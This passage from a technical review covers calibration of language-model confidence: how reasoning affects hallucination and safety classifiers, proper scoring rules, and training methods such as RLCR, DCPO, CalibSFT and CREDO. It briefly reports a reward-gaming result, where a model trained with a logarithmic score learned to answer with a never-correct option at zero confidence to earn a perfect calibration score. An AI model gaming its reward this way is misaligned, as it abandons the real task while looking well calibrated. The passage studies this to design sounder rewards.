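| Perplexity | Token probability | 64 of 96 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| Hidden score | Internal states | 53 of 96 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| Attention score | Internal states | 41 of 96 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
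| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| EigenScore | Spread of the samples' internal states | 48 of 96 | 0.69 → 0.67 |

Reasoning first harmed self-evaluation most. A model that had reasoned before naming Walter Matthau's first film justified a wrong answer by citing "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. A few of the additional answers the team sampled named the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so disagreement between samples still indicated that the answer might be wrong.

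The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Reasoning raised Llama's HaluEval accuracy from 30% to 37% when answers were marked by text matching, but from 40% to 77% when they were marked by similarity of meaning. The added text may have affected the similarity marking, and therefore the labels that the detectors had to predict. None of the listed AUROCs is below 0.5, although many are within 0.01 of it. Cheng and colleagues probably reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, which makes a useless detector look slightly better than chance.

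### When few false alarms are allowed

Some systems use a language model as a classifier, for example to block unsafe requests. The classifier's recall is the share of unsafe texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of safe texts it flags. A service with millions of harmless requests may need a false positive rate of 1% or less.

For example, a classifier might score 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts without reasoning first. It gives a score above 0.9 to 500 unsafe texts and 10 safe ones, a score between 0.5 and 0.9 to 250 unsafe and 240 safe ones, and a lower score to the rest. If it flags everything above 0.5, it is right on 1,500 texts, or 75%. If it flags only those above 0.9, it catches 50% of the unsafe texts and makes 10 false alarms, which is the 1% allowed.

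With reasoning, the classifier gives a score of 0.99 to 850 unsafe and 150 safe texts and 0.01 to all the others. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the 150 false alarms now have the same score as the 850 correct alarms, so no threshold can separate them. Flagging a random fifteenth of the texts scored 0.99 would keep false alarms to about 10 but catch only about 57 unsafe texts, a recall of 6%. AUROC for separating unsafe texts from safe ones would not reveal this problem, since it would rise from 0.81 to 0.85.

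Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this pattern in real classifiers on two tasks. One was to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe, and the other was to flag answers that were unfaithful to a supplied document (hallucinations). The score was the token probability of the label, which the team read either immediately or after the model had finished reasoning. Lynx is a Llama model trained to detect hallucinations, and QwQ is a reasoning model.

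| Model and task | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned, safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Lynx 8B, hallucination | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx 70B, hallucination | 76.4% → 86.5% | 55.9% → 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, hallucination | 81.7% → 83.8% | 51.0% → 32.6% |
| QwQ 32B, hallucination | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
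| R1-Distill 32B, safety | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in most of the 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered average recall in all of them when false positives were limited to 1%. With its ordinary threshold, the fine-tuned Llama caught 76.9% of unsafe texts after reasoning, but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Its recall fell to 46.0% at a limit of 5% false positives, 32.2% at 3% and 13.8% at 1%. The gap in recall between answering with and without reasoning narrowed as the limit rose.

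To see where the certainty came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the label's probability. For a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" began at 9%, rose as vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes came up in the reasoning, and ended at 99%. It also rose on average across all the false alarms. The selection accounts for some of that average rise, because a text counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%, but it doesn't require the probability to end near 100%.

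On the safety tests, reasoning lowered QwQ's recall at the 1% limit from 30.6% to 16.8% with token scores but raised it from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated confidence. Chegini and colleagues conclude that token scores are far better with or without reasoning. Their averages support this for direct answers, but after reasoning the two are nearly level, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine test sets. On some others, its recall was zero, probably because the model gave too few distinct confidence values to allow a fine threshold.

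Their remedy is to average the token scores from the two modes with equal weight. For QwQ on hallucination detection, this gave 86.0% accuracy and 58.0% recall at the 1% limit, better than either mode alone. Reasoning had raised QwQ's recall on two of the six test sets, and averaging raised it further on both. On CovidQA, for example, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. But on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the average was less accurate than answering without reasoning, at 84.1% compared with 89.6%. Adding the direct score takes little computation, since it needs only one more label prediction.

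Changing the prompt helped less. On one test set, telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct classification remained better overall.

### When reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models built on the same base. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 was about as accurate as its counterpart GLM-4 (82.4% against 81.4%), but its AUROC was 0.777 against 0.675 and its ECE was 0.029 against 0.084. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had the higher AUROC. The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the scores for Qwen3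 in reasoning mode are identical to those for QwQ on every test, which looks like a copying error.

The comparison mixes the effects of reasoning and extra training. To separate them, the team put three examples of exploratory reasoning into the prompts of ordinary models. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require retraining.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long R1-Distill 32B reasoned before answering. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy computed from ten direct answers, which used a similar number of tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.89. At the longest reasoning length, a second model that saw only the reasoning predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 for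 R1-Distill's own stated confidence. The test had only 270 questions.

Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and has to find it by writing out alternatives. Their results fit the claim about writing out alternatives, but they don't establish that the model lacks a hidden estimate. A model's activations can hold information that its stated confidence leaves out, as the probe on Gemma 3 4B showed.

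Much of the conflict with the earlier findings comes from how confidence is measured. The final token probability mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. A confidence score the model states can draw on the whole text, including any alternatives the model considered and rejected. QwQ's opposite results on the same safety tests fit this explanation.

It doesn't cover Cheng and colleagues' results, in which stated certainty got worse. There the kind of reasoning may be responsible. Their stated-certainty results come from instruction-trained models, which tend to argue straight towards one answer. Yoon and colleagues tested the difference by editing R1-Distill 32B's reasoning on TriviaQA:

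| Reasoning the model was given | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives hurt both measures most. With straight-line reasoning, the model still ranked answers better than with no reasoning, but it was no better calibrated. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking, because it then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 65% answers were mostly wrong.

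More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration, and its effect depends on the task. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue past the point where they would have stopped, calibration did not reliably improve. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science. The model's average confidence was 6 points too high with no reasoning and 21.3 points too high with a budget of 384 tokens. Considering alternative answers may help much less with this task, because the model is judging other people's confidence rather than whether its own answer is right.

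Explicit reasoning about doubt contributed little in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, as the second row of the table shows. But three of their six reasoning models, including R1-Distill, rarely assessed their own confidence until the researchers forced them to, so these models probably had little training in it. The effect could be larger in a model that developers have rewarded for judging its confidence accurately.

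## Training a model to answer and to state its confidence

Ordinary RLVR doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, because the reward depends only on the answer. A developer can add a second reward for the stated confidence. That reward must be highest, on average, when the model states its true chance of being right, and the model must not be able to get a higher total reward by giving worse answers.

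### Scoring rules that favour honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score is the most familiar example. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average penalty splits in the same way as it did for a group of answers:

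(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If a model is right 70% of the time and the penalty is the absolute gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% gives only 0.30, so the model does best by stating 100%. The logarithmic score is proper. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence.

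### Adding correctness to the reward

A proper score alone does not keep a model accurate. The term p(1 − p) is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could avoid all penalties by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained their RLVR model further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), combines the two goals. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

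R = y − (q − y)²

The expected reward is p minus the average Brier penalty:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when it states *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The best policy is therefore to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability.

In the earlier example, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Answering A with 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49, answering A with 100% confidence gets 0.40, and answering B with 30% confidence gets 0.09. Under ordinary RLVR, answering A would get an average reward of 0.70 at any stated confidence.

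### Why the logarithmic score can fail

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score preserves the incentive for honesty but not the one for correctness. An honest model then earns

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

on average. This is 0 at *p* = 0, falls to about −0.31 at 27%, and doesn't rise above zero again until *p* reaches about 65%. On any question where the model's best answer has a lower chance than that, it earns more from an answer that is surely wrong, with a stated confidence of zero.

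Damani and colleagues generalize this to a reward of λ points for a right answer, minus a penalty S. For a right answer to score at least as well as a wrong one at every confidence level q, its penalty can exceed the wrong answer's by at most λ. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite λ works.

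They tested this with a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence, though −1 was never right. Trained with the Brier score, the model made real predictions and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was zero, while its ECE and Brier score were a perfect 0.00.

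On the HotpotQA questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for the Brier version, with about the same AUROC. Many of these questions were hard enough that the trick would have increased the reward, but the model would have had to discover it during training, whereas the toy prompt included it as an option. Damani and colleagues suspect that the risk depends on the data and model size.

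### What RLCR changed

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5 7B and used the same training questions as the ordinary RLVR runs. The RLCR prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty after answering. Each cell gives the result for RLVR and then for RLCR:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
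| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the tasks it trained on. Discrimination improved along with calibration in every row, so the model did more than lower all its confidence scores. On HotpotQA, though, the RLVR model's token probability already provided much of the information about which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.72. RLCR's advantage was clearer on the six other tests, where token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60.

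The gains were smaller with other starting models. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen3 8B. In both cases, accuracy was within a point of RLVR's.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and its ECE rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model had barely improved calibration.

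Another comparison shows that calibration can improve with little change in accuracy or in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The team trained the finished RLVR model further, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53. The model's confidence now roughly matched its overall accuracy but was barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

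One variant of RLCR did lose accuracy. In the mathematics runs, the model's uncertainty analyses tended to be generic, so the team first fine-tuned it on 500 of its own solutions, paired with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. RLCR after this warm-up gave the best confidence estimates on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 at 72.2% accuracy. But its accuracy on the five other tests was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR and 47.8% for the untrained model.

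The cause was partly superficial, since the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to write arbitrary numbers for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%. AUROC on those tests fell from 0.66 to 0.62, still well above RLVR's 0.52.

### The argument that accuracy and calibration conflict

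Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in one reward does harm accuracy. Their proof concerns a single question. Each possible response has a correctness *R* of 0 or 1 and a confidence φ, and the model's overall confidence *c* is the average of φ over the responses it might write. One training direction raises the average of *R*, and another lowers a penalty ℓ on the gap between *c* and accuracy. Ma and colleagues measure how far the two directions agree by an inner product, which comes out as

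−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ)

A negative value means that a step towards one goal is a step away from the other. The proof that the product is negative assumes that the model is overconfident, which makes ∂ℓ/∂c positive, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which makes the covariance positive.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, with 95% confidence, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 91%, far above its accuracy. If the confidence that goes with each answer can't change, the model can lower its average only by giving a wrong answer more often.

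The example also exposes a weakness in the proof. If the model always wrote the wrong answer, its confidence would fall to 85% but its accuracy would fall to zero, and the gap would grow from 31 points to 85. If it always wrote the right answer, the gap would shrink to 5. The proof overlooks this because it treats accuracy as a fixed target when it differentiates the penalty. With a squared gap and a target that moves with accuracy, the inner product becomes

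2(c − a) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

where *a* is accuracy. The covariance equals Var(R) times the difference between the average confidence of right and wrong responses. That difference is at most 1, so the product is never negative for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

The two theoretical results are compatible. Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible policy for a model that can choose its answer and its stated confidence separately. The conflict concerns a training step on the way to that policy, and it matters most when confidence is tied to the policy. If confidence is the probability of the solution's text, for example, a model can't lower it without making that text less likely, whereas a model that states its confidence can write a smaller number and keep its answer.

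Training can still penalize good reasoning for a badly stated confidence, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Under RLCR, a right answer with stated confidence q gets a reward of 2q − q², which is never negative, and a wrong one gets −q², which is never positive. But GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight responses are right with 90% confidence, one is right with 10% and one is wrong with 90%, their rewards are 0.99, 0.19 and −0.81, and the average is 0.67. The right answer with 10% confidence is below average, so GRPO makes its reasoning less likely, although only the stated confidence was wrong.

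On a question that the model always gets wrong, ordinary RLVR leaves the weights unchanged, whereas RLCR reinforces the response with the lowest stated confidence, including its mistaken reasoning. Such effects should partly cancel over many samples, but they add noise to the training of the answers.

### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), removes this interference. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage computed from correctness alone, and the tokens after it get one computed from the confidence reward:

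R_conf = −|q − t|, with t = ½ · (share of the group that is right) + ½ · y

The group's share is a steadier target than a single 0 or 1, but it is the same for all eight responses to a question. The other half of the target lets the model give higher confidence to its right responses than to its wrong ones.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on five mathematics sets with Qwen3 8B, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and RLCR 56.5%. ECE was similar, at 0.128 for DCPO and 0.139 for RLCR. DCPO's confidence also discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers. On MATH-500, the largest set, AUROC was 0.86 for DCPO, 0.78 for RLCR and 0.48 for ordinary GRPO. When they trained DCPO without separating the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result is better evidence for separating the rewards than the proof is.

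How much accuracy RLCR loses relative to GRPO depends on the prompt. GRPO scored 60.4% on the plain problems but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The second score is less than a point above RLCR's. However, the confidence prompt was new to the GRPO model, and DCPO answered in a similar format without losing accuracy.

DCPO's theoretical guarantee assumes a strictly proper score, but its confidence reward uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the target *t*. If the model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones, *t* is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute gap is smallest at the more common value, so the model maximizes its reward by stating 85%. At a success rate of 30%, it does so by stating 15%. With a squared gap, the best confidences to state would be 70% and 30%.

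### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

Two later studies trained the same methods again. One is by Fan and colleagues, and the other is by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives average accuracy, with the plain-problem figure for GRPO in Ma and colleagues' tests:

| Study and task | RLVR or GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
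|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

RLCR scores 0.2 to 3.9 points lower than ordinary RLVR in five of the six rows, and higher in one. A slightly lower score seems likely in some set-ups, but it isn't inevitable. DCPO stays within two points of ordinary training in every comparison.

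The losses in accuracy are largest on hard problems. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR and GRPO both scored about 90% on MATH-500, but RLCR scored 10 points lower on the 2024 AIME and 5 points lower on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps are about three problems in 2024 and one or two in 2025. But on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored lower with RLCR (28.8%) than with GRPO (36.3%).

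RLCR's reward could explain this pattern. If a model honestly reports its chance *p* of answering correctly, its expected reward is *p*² under RLCR and *p* under ordinary RLVR. Raising the success rate on a question from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the ordinary reward but only 0.0075 to RLCR's. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the ordinary reward and 0.09 to RLCR's. The best answer to each question is the same under both, but RLCR rewards early progress much less on questions the model usually fails. No one has tested this explanation directly. DCPO avoids the problem because its answer tokens still receive the ordinary reward.

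### Models that start with only a few confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models, including Qwen3 8B, and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. They call this starting distribution of stated confidence the confidence prior.

A confidence value that the model rarely writes also gets little reinforcement. As with whole solutions, the average push on its logit is its probability times the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%, and the model says "95%" 98 times out of 100 and "50%" the other two times. The push towards "50%" is about 0.004. If the model used the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.05, or 13 times as strong.

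Wang and colleagues found that ECE fell during RLCR training of Qwen3 8B, while AUROC did not rise and the model kept using few confidence values. A model can produce this pattern by replacing the confidence value it states most often with a lower one. But in their final tests, the RLCR-trained model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, so RLCR achieved more than the training curve shows.

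Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 or 0). Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they then select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model is trained on the confidence targets from all the selected responses, but on the reasoning and answers from only the correct ones. It can therefore learn to state lower confidence in wrong answers without being trained to produce them.

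The results are averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
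| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The combination maintained accuracy and improved both calibration and discrimination. DCPO and three other methods that reward confidence did the same, and all of them raised AUROC on both groups of tests. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the untrained model's ECE on the unfamiliar tests, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

This warm-up did not cause the loss on other tasks that Damani and colleagues saw with theirs. Both warm-ups used the model's own solutions, so the difference may come from the imported analyses, the much smaller set of examples or the later training.

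### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues trace the shortage of values to the practice of having the model write a number at all. Their method, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, the system reads the logits of the two tokens, z_H and z_L, and computes

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

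The confidence *c* can take any value between 0 and 1 and is computed without random sampling. It is also a smooth function of the weights, so training can directly reduce the squared gap between *c* and its target, as in ordinary supervised learning, without relying on the model to sample a better number.

The confidence target is the same mixture of group accuracy and the response's own correctness as in DCPO. Fan and colleagues show that this mixture pulls confidence towards the question's average success rate. With eight responses per question, the ideal confidence is about 56% of the response's own chance of being right plus 44% of the question's success rate. A solution with a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model solves half the time, would get a confidence of 72.5%.

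CREDO also uses confidence to train the answers, giving more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The table gives averages over three training runs of Qwen3 8B. The second row uses the ordinary GRPO model but replaces the confidence it wrote with the probability-weighted average of the digits it might have written.

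| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Programming: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 58.1% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, averaged digits | 70.6% | 0.86 | 0.19 | 58.1% | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 55.3% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.85 | 0.22 | 57.6% | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 60.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

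CREDO preserved accuracy and improved both calibration and discrimination. Among the half of its mathematics answers in which it was most confident, 1.4% were wrong, compared with 4.2% for DCPO, 4.8% for RLCR and 7.3% for GRPO. Users could choose among 372 distinct confidence thresholds with CREDO, compared with 22 with DCPO and 15 with RLCR. When Fan and colleagues tested the models trained on programming on mathematics, CREDO matched GRPO's accuracy of about 56%, and its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for GRPO.

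The GRPO model had no training on confidence, but its digit probabilities (second row of the table) ranked its answers about as well as those of RLCR and DCPO, which had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 on mathematics. In this experiment, then, the apparent gain in discrimination from the two older methods came largely from how the models wrote their numbers. RLCR did improve calibration, especially on programming.

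CREDO improves accuracy less reliably than it improves the model's confidence estimates. Without the extra weight on surprising responses, accuracy in a single run was 72.1% on mathematics and 57.2% on programming, close to GRPO's. The accuracy gain also depends on the weight training gives to calibration. At the chosen weight of 0.03, accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% in that run, but at 0.01 and 0.05 it was about 71%. AUROC was above 0.9 at all three weights.

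In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also give more weight to responses that the model misjudged, but they don't reward calibration. Before grading each response, they ask the model whether it will succeed, and they double the response's weight if the prediction is wrong. On science questions, 24% of the responses predicted to succeed were failures by the end of training, compared with 34% under the underlying method. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.0%, but random reweighting reached 65.4%, so identifying the misjudged responses did not explain the gain. The lower failure rate alone doesn't establish better discrimination, because it also falls when a model predicts success less often.

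### Letting the user set the acceptable risk

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses proper scoring rules to teach a model when to abstain. The model outputs its probability of being right and declines to answer when that probability is too low for the level of risk the user has set. It can also answer in full and flag individual claims as uncertain.

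Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers grew when the model could abstain. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Abstaining at random would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion and leave the ratio unchanged, so the gain is evidence that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree. But the ratio also depends on how often a model abstains, and a small model that fails most problems has many more errors to withhold than GPT-5. A better ratio also doesn't show that training preserved accuracy. Testing that would require switching abstention off and comparing the model with the same model trained by ordinary RLVR.

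On SimpleQA's short factual questions, which were unlike its training problems, the model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly. This is weaker evidence about the error signal, because a model that gets few questions right can achieve a low calibration error by giving low confidence to nearly every answer.

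## Recovering the error signal after an intervention

After an intervention raises a model's accuracy, developers can try to repair its confidence without losing the gain. Rescaling can correct confidence values that are too high but still tend to rank correct answers above wrong ones. If the ranking has become uninformative, the information about errors has to come from another source, such as a different measure of confidence, a second model or the model's activations.

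### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for overconfident image classifiers, is the simplest correction. For a single confidence *p*, it divides the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a temperature and converts the result back into a probability. Developers choose the temperature using answers they have already graded.

Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 99%, 97%, 95% and 90%, and only the 95% answer is wrong. Accuracy is 75%, but average confidence is 95%. A temperature of 3 changes the four values to 82%, 76%, 73% and 68%, which average 75%. This removes the overall overconfidence, but the wrong answer still has lower confidence than only two of the three right answers, so AUROC stays at 0.67.

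Temperature scaling can't bring a confidence above 50% down below 50%, so it can't fully correct an overconfident model that is usually wrong. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds and adds a constant, which removes this limit and normally still preserves the order of the confidences. *Wired for Overconfidence* compares the two methods on the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B, fitting each on half of the model's answers to PopQA's factual questions and testing it on the other half. The expected calibration error was 0.568 before correction, 0.302 with temperature scaling and 0.008 with Platt scaling.

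### Fine-tuning for calibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, examine when further training can recalibrate a preference-trained model without lowering its accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model (one with an ECE of zero) can reach. A model below the threshold can in principle become perfectly calibrated and keep its accuracy, whereas one above it would have to become less accurate. They can't calculate the threshold for a real model, but they infer from their experiments that preference-trained models are usually below it.

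The threshold can't be a hard limit on ordinary ECE. A model that gets 80% of four-option questions right could report 80% confidence in every answer, which would give it an ECE of zero without changing any answer. The threshold makes more sense as a rough description of how far fine-tuning can raise accuracy before calibration suffers, and it is unrelated to discrimination.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the repair for models below the threshold, is SFT on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. To raise accuracy further, Xiao and colleagues also trained models to predict the text of the questions. This version, regularized CFT (RCFT), adds a penalty to limit the damage to calibration. It sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and pulls the model's confidence in each bin towards its accuracy there.

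The table gives ECE and accuracy on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Preference-trained | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.195, 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.024, 64.1% | 0.090, 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 43.4% | 0.060 | 0.038, 44.8% | 0.047, 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 62.1% | 0.067 | 0.054, 66.1% | 0.099, 85.1% |
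| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 63.3% | 0.080 | 0.065, 65.1% | 0.098, 83.0% |

CFT improved calibration more than temperature scaling did in all four models, and accuracy rose slightly. But on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, CFT did much better than temperature scaling for OLMo 2 and Mistral, about the same for Tülu 3 and slightly worse for Vicuna.

RCFT's accuracy gains are harder to believe because they are 17 to 23 points on questions from the training sources but only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge. Some test questions may closely resemble training questions, so these results are weak evidence of a general tradeoff between accuracy and calibration.

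Unlike temperature scaling, fine-tuning can change how a model's answers rank by confidence. SFT after reinforcement learning improved AUROC in Xie and colleagues' experiment. CFT may also improve it, but Xiao and colleagues didn't measure AUROC.

### Adding a classifier or a probe

Another option is to leave the model alone and find a better way to read its errors. Damani and colleagues compared several readings of the same answers from their two RLVR models. Besides the separate classifier that read the mathematics model's solutions, they trained one for the HotpotQA model, and a linear probe on each model's last-layer activations. The table gives the AUROC of each reading, and its ECE on HotpotQA:

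| Reading | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, ECE | Six other tests, AUROC | Mathematics, AUROC | Five other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

On HotpotQA, token probability ranked answers better than the classifier did, and recording it takes almost no extra computation. The classifier's ranking was clearly better only on mathematics.

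Besides training the classifier, developers have to keep a second model with 7 billion parameters in memory and run it on every new answer. The classifier's AUROC also dropped to 0.58 and 0.55 on tests unlike its training data, so developers would probably need marked answers from the task the system will perform.

A linear probe takes much less compute because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Damani and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, but they used only the last layer, so this score may understate how much information about correctness the activations contain. In DeepSeek 7B, which has about 30 layers, Miao and colleagues found the most useful information about correctness in layers 17 to 21.

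### Intervening only on suspect answers

A developer can also limit the damage by using an intervention only where the original answer looks wrong. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this purpose called CLAP. It compresses each layer's activations at the end of an answer to 128 numbers and passes them through a small neural network that estimates whether the answer is wrong.

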